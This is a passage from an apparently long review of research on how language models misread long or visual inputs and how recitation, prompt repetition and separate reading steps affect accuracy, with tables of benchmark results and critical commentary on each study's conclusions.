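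The paper gives only totals, but the lower bound introduced earlier applies. At 30,000 tokens, Llama answered 61% of the exam problems wrongly and recited 97% correctly, so it answered at least 58% wrongly despite a correct recitation. Without filler, that share was at most 36.8%, because Llama gave no more wrong answers than that in total. It therefore rose by at least 21.2 points. The same calculation for all eight combinations gives:

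| Model and task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, 30,000 tokens | Exact recitation, 30,000 tokens | Recited but wrong, no filler | Recited but wrong, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, exam questions | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | at most 36.8% | at least 58.0% |
| Llama, mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% | at most 12.2% | at least 13.5% |
| Llama, coding | 57.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% | at most 42.7% | at least 79.5% |
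| Llama, sums | 96.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% | at most 4.0% | at least 72.0% |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54.1% | 33.8% | 68.5% | at most 45.9% | at least 34.7% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 70.6% | 36.4% | 84.6% | at most 29.4% | at least 48.2% |
| Mistral, coding | 34.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% | at most 65.2% | at least 91.0% |
| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | at most 32.0% | at least 97.0% |

The clearest case is Mistral on sums, where it recited 99% of the lists of variables exactly but got only 2% of the sums right. For Llama on mathematics, the guaranteed increase is only 1.3 points, so problems it couldn't recite might account for most of the drop. The bound shows no increase for Mistral on exam questions, because its recitation also got much worse at this length.

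These results don't prove that the models took in the evidence when they answered. The recitation prompt ended with the heading "Problem Description", which also stood directly above the evidence. A model that copies by matching context only had to find the earlier heading and repeat the text after it. The answering prompt for exam questions gave no such cue. It ended with "The correct option is" and allowed only a number as the answer.

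Llama therefore had to choose an option without first writing anything about a problem 30,000 tokens back. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so with an accuracy of 39%, Llama may often not have used the problem at all. Those errors would be perception errors that occurred only during answering. But the ban on written working can't be the whole explanation, because the models did even worse on the sums, where they could work step by step.

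### Whether length is the cause

Du and colleagues tried three variants to find out whether the essays were distracting the models. In the first, they replaced the essays with blank space. In the second, they masked the filler, which means that the model could not attend to it but the evidence remained just as many positions away from the question. In the third, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stood next to the question. These are the percentage points that Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of filler:

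| Task | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Coding | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Sums | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance. The distance between the evidence and the question also seems to matter for some tasks, since moving the evidence next to the question cut the loss on sums from 48 to 20 points but barely changed the loss on exam questions. Small differences in the table mean little because each experiment was run only once. For these variants, they report only accuracy, with no recitation score for comparison.

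A later replication casts doubt on the conclusion about length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking test on 1,000 exam questions with two other small models and again found losses of 11 to 18 points. Liu then tested masking on a much simpler task, in which the model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and give the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random numbers, Qwen2.5-1.5B was almost always right. Masking the same text lowered its accuracy by 46 points.

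Masking therefore itself harms performance, probably because it creates long gaps in position that never occur in training. Blank space may be harmful in a similar way. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space.

In Liu's lookup task, accuracy fell most when the filler was other sentences about secret codes. Across five small models and contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% when no other sentence gave a code for the same word, and 25–52% when at least one did. However, when a word such as "river" had more than one code, nothing in the prompt marked which was correct, so many of the answers scored as wrong are hardly errors.

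Liu did not test exam questions with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, so the cause of the drop at 30,000 tokens is still unknown. But the main finding of Du and colleagues, that their models got much worse at answering problems they could still recite, doesn't depend on the cause.

### Newer models

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are old and small, and larger models in the same study were already less affected. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. The published results for Claude are less reliable because the rows for sums and coding are identical.

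Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on school mathematics problems, placing each one among many others that came with solutions. When the target problem was at the end, every model solved 86–100% of the 50 problems at each length up to 64,000 tokens. When it was in the middle of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 8%, compared with 96% at the end. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, solved 68% in the middle, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did equally well in both positions.

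Many errors seemed to come from failing to find the right problem. Among the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A model that answers a neighbouring problem has made a perception error, even if its arithmetic is correct.

Surrounding text can also affect how long a model reasons and how accurately it answers. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad-level mathematics problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its reasoning traces became about half as long. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

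The researchers read traces from Qwen3-32B on a different set of mathematics problems and found no sign that the model had misunderstood the task. It mentioned the Shakespeare passage only to dismiss it as irrelevant. With the passage present, the text before the model's first candidate answer was about 12% shorter, but the text after that answer, where a model typically checks its work, was 36% shorter.

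To test whether irrelevant text makes a model stop reasoning sooner, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens of finished reasoning traces and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of it. The traces were the same in both conditions, so the irrelevant text itself made the model stop sooner. A model could therefore read a problem correctly but answer it wrongly because it stopped before catching its own mistake, which would be an evaluation error. The researchers did not test whether the model could restate the problems accurately, so subtle misreadings remain possible.

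### Looking up a value in the middle of a task

A model that reads well when reading is the whole task can also read badly during another task. Whitecross and Rahimi (*RecaLLM*, 2026) gave models a long table of numbers, called keys, each paired with a random string such as "oWIO76jOH4". In one task, the prompt stated the key and the model had to give the matching string. In the other, the model first had to solve a mathematics problem whose answer was the key.

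One study tested five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At context lengths of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gave the right string 80.6% of the time when the prompt stated the key, but only 27.1% of the time when it had to calculate the key. For Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, the figures were 72.9% and 53.4%. The models usually solved the mathematics, so wrong keys don't explain the gap.

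Whitecross and Rahimi then checked whether the models were failing to find the entry or failing to copy it. They took cases in which a model had calculated the right key, cut the answer off where the model began to look up the string, and inserted a short passage that stated the key and reproduced the start of the table entry. The model then only had to copy the rest. Llama still succeeded just 40.7% of the time and Qwen3-8B 52.5%.

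In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880, then listed more than 250 keys from the table and gave the string "aNdVypRo8F" instead of the correct "oWIO76jOH4". When the researchers inserted "2880," exactly as it appeared in the table, the model wrote the same wrong string.

Added length is unlikely to explain this. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B wrote only 236 more tokens on average when it had to calculate the key, but its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 47.6%. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that related text in the model's working interferes with copying. That would fit the earlier account of copying by context, because by the time the model looks up 2880, the number has appeared several times in its calculations with no string after it.

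They also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can switch into a copying mode, in which the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the preceding text. When the model had to calculate the key first, this version gave the right string 92.8% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a version with the same training but without the restriction. When the prompt stated the key, the gap was much smaller, 96.7% against 89.5%. Preventing miscopying therefore helped more when the model had to reason first. So far, this has been tested only on models of this small size.

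In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) found similar lookup errors within a longer calculation. They gave QwQ, a reasoning model, a list of numbers and a target, and asked for the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. The model typically went through the list, subtracted each number from the target and checked whether the result had already appeared. Accuracy fell steadily as the lists grew and reached zero at 1,000 numbers.

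The arithmetic was rarely at fault. Of the equations that Ding and colleagues extracted from the traces, 98% were correct. The calculations also don't build on one another, so an error at one position doesn't spoil the rest. The failures came from two kinds of lookup error:

- **Wrong positions.** In one list, numbers 74 to 76 were −5377, −22651 and 27401. The model skipped −22651 and assigned 27401 to position 75, which shifted every later position by one.
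- **Missed pairs.** In another case, the target was 1973 and the model had reached −29780. It correctly calculated that it needed 31753, then wrote that this number was not present. In fact, 31753 was at position 156, and the model had written it down when it passed that position.

The more common error was wrong positions in short lists and missed pairs in long ones. Both are perception errors, but scoring only the final answer would make them look like failures to carry out the method.

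Ding and colleagues observe that models usually handle such lookups well in isolation, but they give no separate lookup scores for the same lists. They also had GPT-5 examine QwQ's wrong answers across the whole benchmark, and it found forgotten or misread information in 71.1% of them. It also found poor exploration of alternatives in 89.2%, so many traces contained both problems, and 71.1% is not necessarily the share of failures caused by misreading.

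### Listing the evidence without using it

The opposite failure occurs when a model includes the evidence in its own answer but doesn't act on it. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally for questions about images. Let *e* be the evidence that a model extracts from an image, *Q* the question and *d* the decision to make. *P* is the correct procedure for getting an answer from the evidence, and *Â* is the model's answer.

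- In a **perceptual failure**, *e* does not contain what the decision requires.
- In a **process failure**, *e* contains it, but *Â* ≠ *P(e, Q, d)*.

These correspond to perception errors and evaluation errors. Dai and colleagues also define **process–answer consistency**, which is 1 if *Â* = *P(e, Q, d)* and 0 otherwise. It resembles the measure that Somov and colleagues used to check whether a decision matched the model's own list. A consistent answer can still be wrong, for example if the model overlooks one of two cars and reports the colour of the other. A tester therefore also has to compare the evidence with the image.

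In the main experiment, five models answered questions such as "What color is the car?" about photographs showing several cars of different colours. The correct response was to list the possibilities or ask which car the user meant. Dai and colleagues compared four conditions. The models received the plain question, an instruction to list the candidates first, a picture with the candidates marked, or a marked picture with instructions to inspect the candidates, judge whether only one fits and then decide. These are the shares of responses that committed to a single answer anyway:

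| Model | Plain question | List candidates first | Marked picture | Marked picture and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

Marking the cars made little difference to four of the five models, so poor visibility was probably not their problem. The instructions made a large difference to all five. With the instructions, at least 99% of responses to pictures with only one candidate still gave a direct answer, so the models were not simply asking for clarification every time.

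According to the paper's abstract, models that correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time. But that figure comes from the plain question, without an instruction to list anything. With the instruction, the rate ranged from 10% to 85%. Those rates may include some perception errors, because they don't separate responses that listed every car from those that missed some.

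The answers that named only one colour may also not all have been errors. "The car" implies that the user has one car in mind, and a model might reasonably assume that this is the most prominent one. The detailed instructions told the models to check for ambiguity, so those instructions may have worked partly by revealing which response the researchers wanted. The most convincing cases are those in which a model lists three cars and then names one colour without saying why it chose that car. The list and the answer are then in the same response, which removes the doubt that comes with separate conversations.

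Dai and colleagues also showed models photographs of activities and asked which stage each had reached, for example whether a tool had touched an object yet. For photographs of physical changes, average accuracy rose from 26.7% with a plain question to 80.0% when the prompt named the right distinction and explained what to check. Such a prompt also directs the models to the relevant detail and narrows the choice to two stages, so the gain doesn't show that they had already seen that detail. On craft activities, accuracy fell from 79.2% when the prompt gave only the two possible stages to 42.9% when it also gave an explanation.

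Models can also reproduce text without using it well. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems of 64,000 tokens. Every model, including Claude Opus 4.5, was less accurate when its reasoning trace repeated more of the input. The copying may not cause the errors, since a model may return to the text more often when it is struggling with a hard problem.

### How reading can succeed alone and fail within a task

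The recitation and lookup results are compatible because the tasks make different demands. When a model recites a document from the start, the instruction specifies what to write, and each copied word helps it find the next. When it needs a single fact during a calculation, it has to recognise that it needs the fact, find it without the preceding text as a guide, and keep it apart from similar items in its working.

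Suppose the expense policy sets a different daily meal limit for each of 60 cities. When asked to copy the list, a model reproduces it perfectly, including "Lisbon, $70". In a separate conversation, it judges a report from Lisbon. It correctly adds up the day's meals to $82, but writes the limit as "$90", which is the limit for Madrid, and approves the report. The model misread the limit while judging, but comparing the copy with the verdict would suggest an evaluation error, because the copy was correct and the verdict was wrong.

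In the tests by Du and colleagues, the wrong answers that followed a correct recitation could include both misreadings of this kind and evaluation errors, and the proportions are unknown.

A tester can separate some of these cases by also checking the facts in the model's working against the source, as Ding and colleagues did with positions and numbers. If the working gives Lisbon's limit as $90, the model made a perception error. If it gives $70 and the model still approves meals costing $82, the model made an evaluation error. If the working doesn't mention the limit, the cause remains unclear, as it did in the exam-question test, where the model wrote only the number of an option.

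## Separating, repeating or replacing the reading step

Another way to look for perception errors is to change how a model reads its input and see whether its verdicts improve. Researchers have made reading a separate step, given models the same input twice, and replaced a model's reading with a better one. A higher score means the change helped, but the model may have read the input correctly without it.

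### Describing each image before solving a puzzle

Wang and colleagues separated reading from solving on puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a green shape rotates, and the position of a yellow square in the corner indicates how far. People find these puzzles easy, and AI companies have cited their models' scores as evidence of reasoning ability.

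Wang and colleagues suspected that models often fail because they misread the grids. In their two-stage test, a model first described each image separately. A model then received the images and the descriptions and solved the puzzle. For comparison, models also solved the puzzles from the images alone in a single request.

They used three sets of puzzles:

- **Mini-ARC** has smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules than ARC.
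- **Bongard-LOGO** shows drawings that share a concept and drawings that lack it. The model has to sort new drawings into the two groups.
- **ACRE** shows which objects are present when a board lights up. The model has to predict what the board will do with other combinations of objects.

These are the shares of puzzles solved:

| Puzzles | Weaker model alone | With its own descriptions | With the stronger model's descriptions | Stronger model alone |
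|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 32.89% | 34.22% |
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, o1) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 31.54% | 52.03% |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o, o1) | 62% | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o) | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93% |

The weaker model did better on every set when it first wrote its own descriptions. On Mini-ARC, it solved 30 of the 149 puzzles, up from 12, which is a large relative gain but a small number of puzzles.

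With the stronger model's descriptions, the weaker model usually came close to the stronger one's score, except on Mini-ARC, where o1 stayed about 20 points ahead. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had seen Mini-ARC in training, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ARC-AGI, the better-known version of the benchmark. It may also have been better at finding Mini-ARC's rules.

### What happened to the errors

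Wang and colleagues then read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They counted misreading the examples or the new input as a perception error, and inferring the wrong rule or applying it incorrectly as a reasoning error, which corresponds to an evaluation error.

| Puzzles in sample | Reading step | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Total |
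|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, 50 | None | 39 | 5 | 44 |
| Mini-ARC, 50 | GPT-4o's own descriptions | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 | None | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 | GPT-4o's own descriptions | 13 | 14 | 27 |
| ACRE, 50 | None | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| ACRE, 50 | LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| ACRE, 50 | GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Reasoning errors on Mini-ARC rose because correcting a misreading can expose a later failure. The same happened on Bongard-LOGO, where perception errors fell by 19 but total errors fell by only 11.

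The paper's figure of about 80% of failures coming from perception errors therefore overstates how many puzzles better perception would solve. The exception is ACRE. GPT-4o's descriptions eliminated the 25 perception errors that remained with LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, and total errors fell by 23, so misreading was LLaVA-1.5's main obstacle on those puzzles.

### Whether better perception explains the whole gain

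Wang and colleagues argue that the gain from a model's own descriptions comes only from better perception, because the descriptions don't make the rule any easier to infer. But the extra description stage also changes several other things.

Describing the images turns the puzzle into text, which may be easier for a language model to reason about. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o solved 70% of the Bongard-LOGO puzzles from the descriptions alone, compared with 62% from the images and 73% from both. On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 solved 32% from descriptions, 22% from images and 34.5% from both. Most of the gain therefore came from the text, which could have helped either by correcting misreadings or by making the images easier for the model to compare.

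The extra stage also adds computation, because the model processes each image in its own request and writes a paragraph about it before looking for the rule. In the single-request version, it has to take in all the images and find the rule in the same request.

The instructions for the descriptions also contain hints. According to the Mini-ARC prompt, the model's observations should "help downstream reasoning models discover transformation rules" and include the shape and location of objects, which can be large or overlap. ARC rules typically concern objects, so treating a grid as a set of objects is a step towards the solution. A tester could measure the effect of these hints by adding them to the single-request prompt.

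Another doubt comes from a sample description in the paper, which calls the colours "value 3" and "value 1". A model couldn't tell from a coloured picture that green is 3, so the model that wrote the description had apparently received the grid as numbers. If that was also true of the Mini-ARC tests, some of the perception errors there were failures to recognise shapes in a table of numbers, which people also find difficult.

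The sample description also puts two green cells in the top row, but they are in the second. A model's own descriptions can evidently contain misreadings and still raise its overall score.

LLaVA-1.5's score on ACRE puzzles rose from 34.5% to 82.5% when it used GPT-4o's descriptions instead of its own. Both conditions included a separate reading step and extra text, so most of the 48-point rise must come from the quality of the descriptions. GPT-4o might have chosen more useful details as well as reported them more accurately, but it saw each image separately, so it could not pass on the answer. The 12.5-point gain from LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions is much harder to interpret.

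All these models are old, and the best current ones have almost solved ARC. As of November 2026, the *Results* leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are within about two points of it on both. When Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, the best general-purpose model scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores don't show how much of the rise came from better perception and how much from better reasoning.

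GPT-6.2 also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must gather information by interacting with its surroundings. Scores on that test depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with software that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The reasoning settings also differed, but the gap suggests that a model can lose many points by failing to retain what it has seen or worked out.

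### Replacing the transcript of handwritten homework

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used supplied transcripts to study the grading of handwritten homework in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*. They collected 1,334 solutions from 29 students in a university electrical circuits course. The pages mix equations, text and hand-drawn diagrams. One model transcribed each page, describing the diagrams in words. GPT-5.1 then graded the transcript, using the problem, a reference solution and a rubric that listed deductions for mistakes such as wrong equations or missing units.

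For 513 of the solutions, experts also prepared correct transcripts. Because GPT-5.1 did the grading every time, differences between the rows below come from the transcripts:

| Source of transcript | Solutions with a transcription error | Agreement on whether the student made any mistake | Agreement on exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
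| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |

Replacing GPT-5.1's own transcripts with the experts' raised its agreement with an expert's exact deductions by 12.5 percentage points, so misreading was making its grading less accurate. Replacing Gemini 3's transcripts barely helped, although more than a third of them contained an error. Only 7.6% of Gemini 3's transcription errors changed a grade, compared with 17.9% of GPT-5.1's.

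Even when GPT-5.1 graded from expert transcripts, its deductions differed from the expert's on a quarter of the solutions. Misread handwriting can't explain these differences. Many are probably evaluation errors, but some may be matters of opinion, since a graduate teaching assistant who graded the original pages also differed from the expert on 19%.

The ranking of transcribers may slightly favour Gemini. The experts made their transcripts by correcting Gemini 2.5 Pro's output, and the same model then compared the other transcripts with the corrected ones. Sun and colleagues checked those comparisons on 186 transcripts from three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91% of the errors an expert had marked, and 92% of the errors it reported were real.

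Misread symbols changed the grade about 20% of the time, and misread diagrams often less than 10%, so a correct grade is weak evidence that the model read the whole page correctly. A misread diagram that doesn't change the grade could still ruin another task, such as converting the student's drawing into a file for circuit-simulation software.

### Flagging likely misreadings and grading again

A school normally has no expert transcripts, so Sun and colleagues also tested a way to catch transcription errors without them. They summarised the typical errors in the 513 transcripts and had GPT-5.1 look for similar ones in transcripts of the other 821 solutions. Only solutions that had lost points went through a second round of grading. If GPT-5.1 was unsure about a suspected error, a teaching assistant graded the solution. GPT-5.1 regraded the rest using a report of the suspected errors.

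Agreement on exact deductions rose from 69.9% to 74.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts and from 66.9% to 75.8% with GPT-5.1's. The teaching assistant graded 3.3% of the solutions in the Gemini case and 4.4% in the GPT-5.1 case. Even if all of these changed from disagreement to agreement, they would account for only 3.3 of the 4.5 points gained with Gemini and 4.4 of the 8.9 gained with GPT-5.1, so the automatic regrading must have contributed at least the rest.

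Part of that contribution may come from GPT-5.1's second attempt at grading rather than from corrected misreadings. A fairer comparison would have the model regrade the same solutions without the list of suspected errors.

Regrading can also excuse real mistakes. Suppose a transcript contains "R = I/V", which is the wrong formula for resistance. The student may have written it, or the transcriber may have misread "R = V/I". A model that expects correct physics could attribute the error to transcription and restore the student's points. Conversely, a transcriber may silently correct a student's wrong formula. If the solution then receives full marks, it never reaches the second round, because Sun and colleagues regraded only solutions with deductions. They chose this rule because transcription errors mostly led to unjustified deductions.

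### Extracting evidence before scoring

The essay-grading system AutoSCORE, published in September 2025, works with typed rather than handwritten answers. Its first step extracts the evidence the rubric requires. In one science task, students earn points for a valid conclusion and for suggesting improvements to an experiment, so the model records whether the conclusion is valid and counts the suggested improvements of each kind. A second step then assigns the score.

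Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the ARC study, compared this with scoring in a single step. They used 6,656 student answers in four sets. These are the shares of scores that matched the human score exactly, before and after adding the extraction step:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 58.8% → 63.2% | 42.6% → 46.2% | 29.3% → 35.0% |
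| Biology answers | 81.9% → 80.6% | 81.6% → 73.9% | 18.2% → 18.4% |
| English answers | 54.8% → 60.4% | 46.3% → 53.2% | 43.0% → 49.2% |
| Essays | 28.0% → 26.9% | 34.0% → 48.8% | 12.8% → 16.5% |

Accuracy rose in nine of the twelve combinations and fell in three. The paper's text gives 26.9% as the increase in GPT-4o's accuracy on essays, but in its results table 26.9% is the new accuracy, which is slightly lower than before. GPT-4o's score on essays did rise, from 0.251 to 0.344, on a different measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

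Extraction helped most consistently on the English answers, whose rubric has four components. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model already did well on the biology rubric, which mainly requires counting key elements, so extraction could add little there but could introduce mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared extracted counts with human annotators' counts on 370 biology answers, and 14% differed.

AutoSCORE's first step, extraction, combines reading with judgement, because the model must decide whether a student's conclusion is *valid*. On 258 science answers, the extraction step's decisions about this matched the human annotators' 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have overlooked the conclusion, or read it correctly and misjudged it. Asking the model first to quote the conclusion and then to judge its validity would separate these two errors.

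### Reading the question again

Most language models process text in one direction, so each token can attend only to earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt contains the expense report first and the policy second. The model processes "two glasses of wine" on line 23 before it reaches the ban on alcohol. At the ban, it can attend to line 23 but can't update how it processed that line. If the prompt appears twice, the second copy of line 23 comes after the first copy of the ban, so the model can use the ban when it processes that line again.

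In *Question Tokens Deserve More Attention*, Han, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested whether such late information causes difficulty. They added corrections to school mathematics problems, for example first saying that a puzzle takes 15 minutes, then changing it to 10. Accuracy fell as they added more corrections. This fits the explanation, although each correction also makes the problem more confusing in general.

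They then tried several instructions that encourage careful reading. The most successful told the model to read the question step by step, reconsider each sentence in light of the ones after it, and refer back to these steps when answering. These are GPT-4's scores on three sets of mathematics problems, taking the most common of three answers:

| Instruction | GSM8K | ASDiv | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
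| None | 92.60% | 91.42% | 71.15% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 94.91% | 93.83% | 73.91% |
| Repeat the question before answering | 85.00% | 86.67% | 74.31% |
| Read step by step, reconsidering each sentence | 96.66% | 94.61% | 76.28% |

The reading instruction scored highest on all three sets, but it beat thinking step by step by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Asking the model to repeat the question lowered its scores on GSM8K and ASDiv by several points. Restating the question in the same reply can therefore hurt performance as well as help it.

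Han and colleagues also sorted the errors on GSM8K by type. Compared with thinking step by step, the reading instruction led to 21 fewer misunderstandings of the question, 9 fewer calculation errors and 8 fewer missing steps, so almost half of the reduction was in errors other than misunderstandings. An instruction to read carefully may also make a model calculate more carefully, or may prevent small misreadings that later look like calculation errors.

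The counts call for some caution because they add up to 38 fewer errors, whereas the accuracy scores imply only 23 fewer wrong answers. Either some answers contained several types of error or the counts come from different runs.

A separate experiment increased attention to the question directly by multiplying the relevant attention weights by 1.5 and then rescaling all the weights. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on AQuA by about 5%. The change added no text to the prompt, so extra length can't explain the gain. The model may have missed parts of the question, or it may have read them all but given them too little weight.

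### Repeating the prompt

A simpler method is to paste the entire prompt in twice. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and asked them to answer without reasoning first. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened it in none.

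A difference counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. If repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass this threshold by chance, split roughly evenly between gains and losses. Instead, 47 showed significant gains and none showed significant losses.

The largest gains came on tasks designed to benefit from repetition. In one, the prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% with one copy of the prompt to 97.33% with two. The model processes the first list before it learns which position matters, but a second copy lets it go through the names again after seeing the question. On multiple-choice tests, repetition also helped more when the options came before the question.

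The model may have read every name correctly on the first pass without tracking the names' positions in the list, because it had not yet been asked for a position. A correct copy of the list would therefore be compatible with both the 21% and the 97% figures.

When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repetition helped in 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. They point out that models often begin their reasoning by repeating parts of the question, so a second copy may add little. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Current models usually reason before answering, so they would probably gain less from repeated text.

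To test whether repeating the prompt helped only because it added length, Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with periods to the length of the repeated version. The padding did not help, so the content of the second copy seems to matter, although later work on images shows that some kinds of filler help models more than others.

### A second look at an image

In *Replay Before You Reply* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues extended the method to questions about images. An image usually comes before the question, so a model can't use the question to pick out relevant details as it processes the image. They repeated both the image and the question, so the model processed the second copy of the image after reading the question.

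Average scores on 12 benchmarks rose slightly for all 12 models tested. GPT-5.4 mini gained 1.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.3 and Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.1. In one open-weight model, the second copy's attention shifted depending on the question. For instance, when the question was about the colour of a player's bib, attention moved from the ball and the player kicking it to the player wearing the bib.

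With the second copy, the nine open-weight models gained about 1.1 points on reasoning benchmarks and 0.5 on perception benchmarks, while the three commercial models gained about 1.3 on both. One might expect the largest gains on perception benchmarks if the second copy mainly corrected misreadings. These results are only weak evidence against that explanation, because a model also has to read the image correctly to solve a reasoning problem.

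The stronger evidence comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues repeated the question but put a plain white picture between the two copies instead of the original image. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, this improved the average reasoning score by 1.6 points over repeating the question alone, and by 1.1 points over repeating the real image. A white picture can't correct a misreading of the original. Compared with repeating the question alone, the white picture also improved Gemma-3-12B's score by 0.9 points, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B's by only 0.1.

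To find out what the white picture was doing, they blocked the model's direct access to the original image and question when it answered. It could use only what it had stored while processing the white picture, plus the cue "Answer:". Under this restriction, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 35.8 points higher than with the cue alone. With normal access to the image and question, the gain was 39.4 points. The model had evidently stored information at the white picture's positions that it could use for the answer.

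The kind of filler mattered a great deal in this test. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a block of spaces raised the score by 32.2 points, while a block of dots lowered it by 0.9. This weakens Leviathan and colleagues' control, which used periods, because models may be unable to use periods as working space. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that spaces helped much less in ordinary answering than in this test.

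Repeating images still helped when the prompt allowed reasoning. For a text-only Qwen model, repeating the question added 3.1 points with direct answers but only 0.7 with reasoning allowed. For a related model that accepts images, repeating the image and question added 1.3 points with direct answers and 1.4 with reasoning allowed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can repeat the words of a question in its reasoning but can't process the image again.

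### Reciting the relevant part

For long documents, repeating everything would double an input that is already too long. Du and colleagues instead had models recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. They tested this on Mistral-7B with school mathematics problems, adding various amounts of unrelated text:

| Tokens of unrelated text | Direct answer | Recite, then solve |
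|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

With 26,250 tokens of unrelated text, recitation almost doubled the share of correct answers, so it evidently removed much of the harm from the long input. But it also raised the share by 5.6 points when there was no unrelated text. Part of the benefit must therefore have another cause, such as repeating the problem or giving the model an extra step to process it.

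The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-input benchmark. On inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, recitation raised accuracy by 0 to 2.6 points on one task and by 2.0 to 4.0 points on the other. The largest gain was from 68.4% to 72.4%, at 32,000 tokens.

Recitation can also lower accuracy. On RULER, the open-weight models often failed to find the right evidence and were less accurate than when they answered directly. A model that solves the problem from its recitation alone can't use a fact it left out, such as the wine on line 23 of an expense report.

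Keeping the original in the final prompt, as AutoSCORE does, avoids that problem, although the verdict may then not depend on the recitation.

### Why a gain does not prove a misreading

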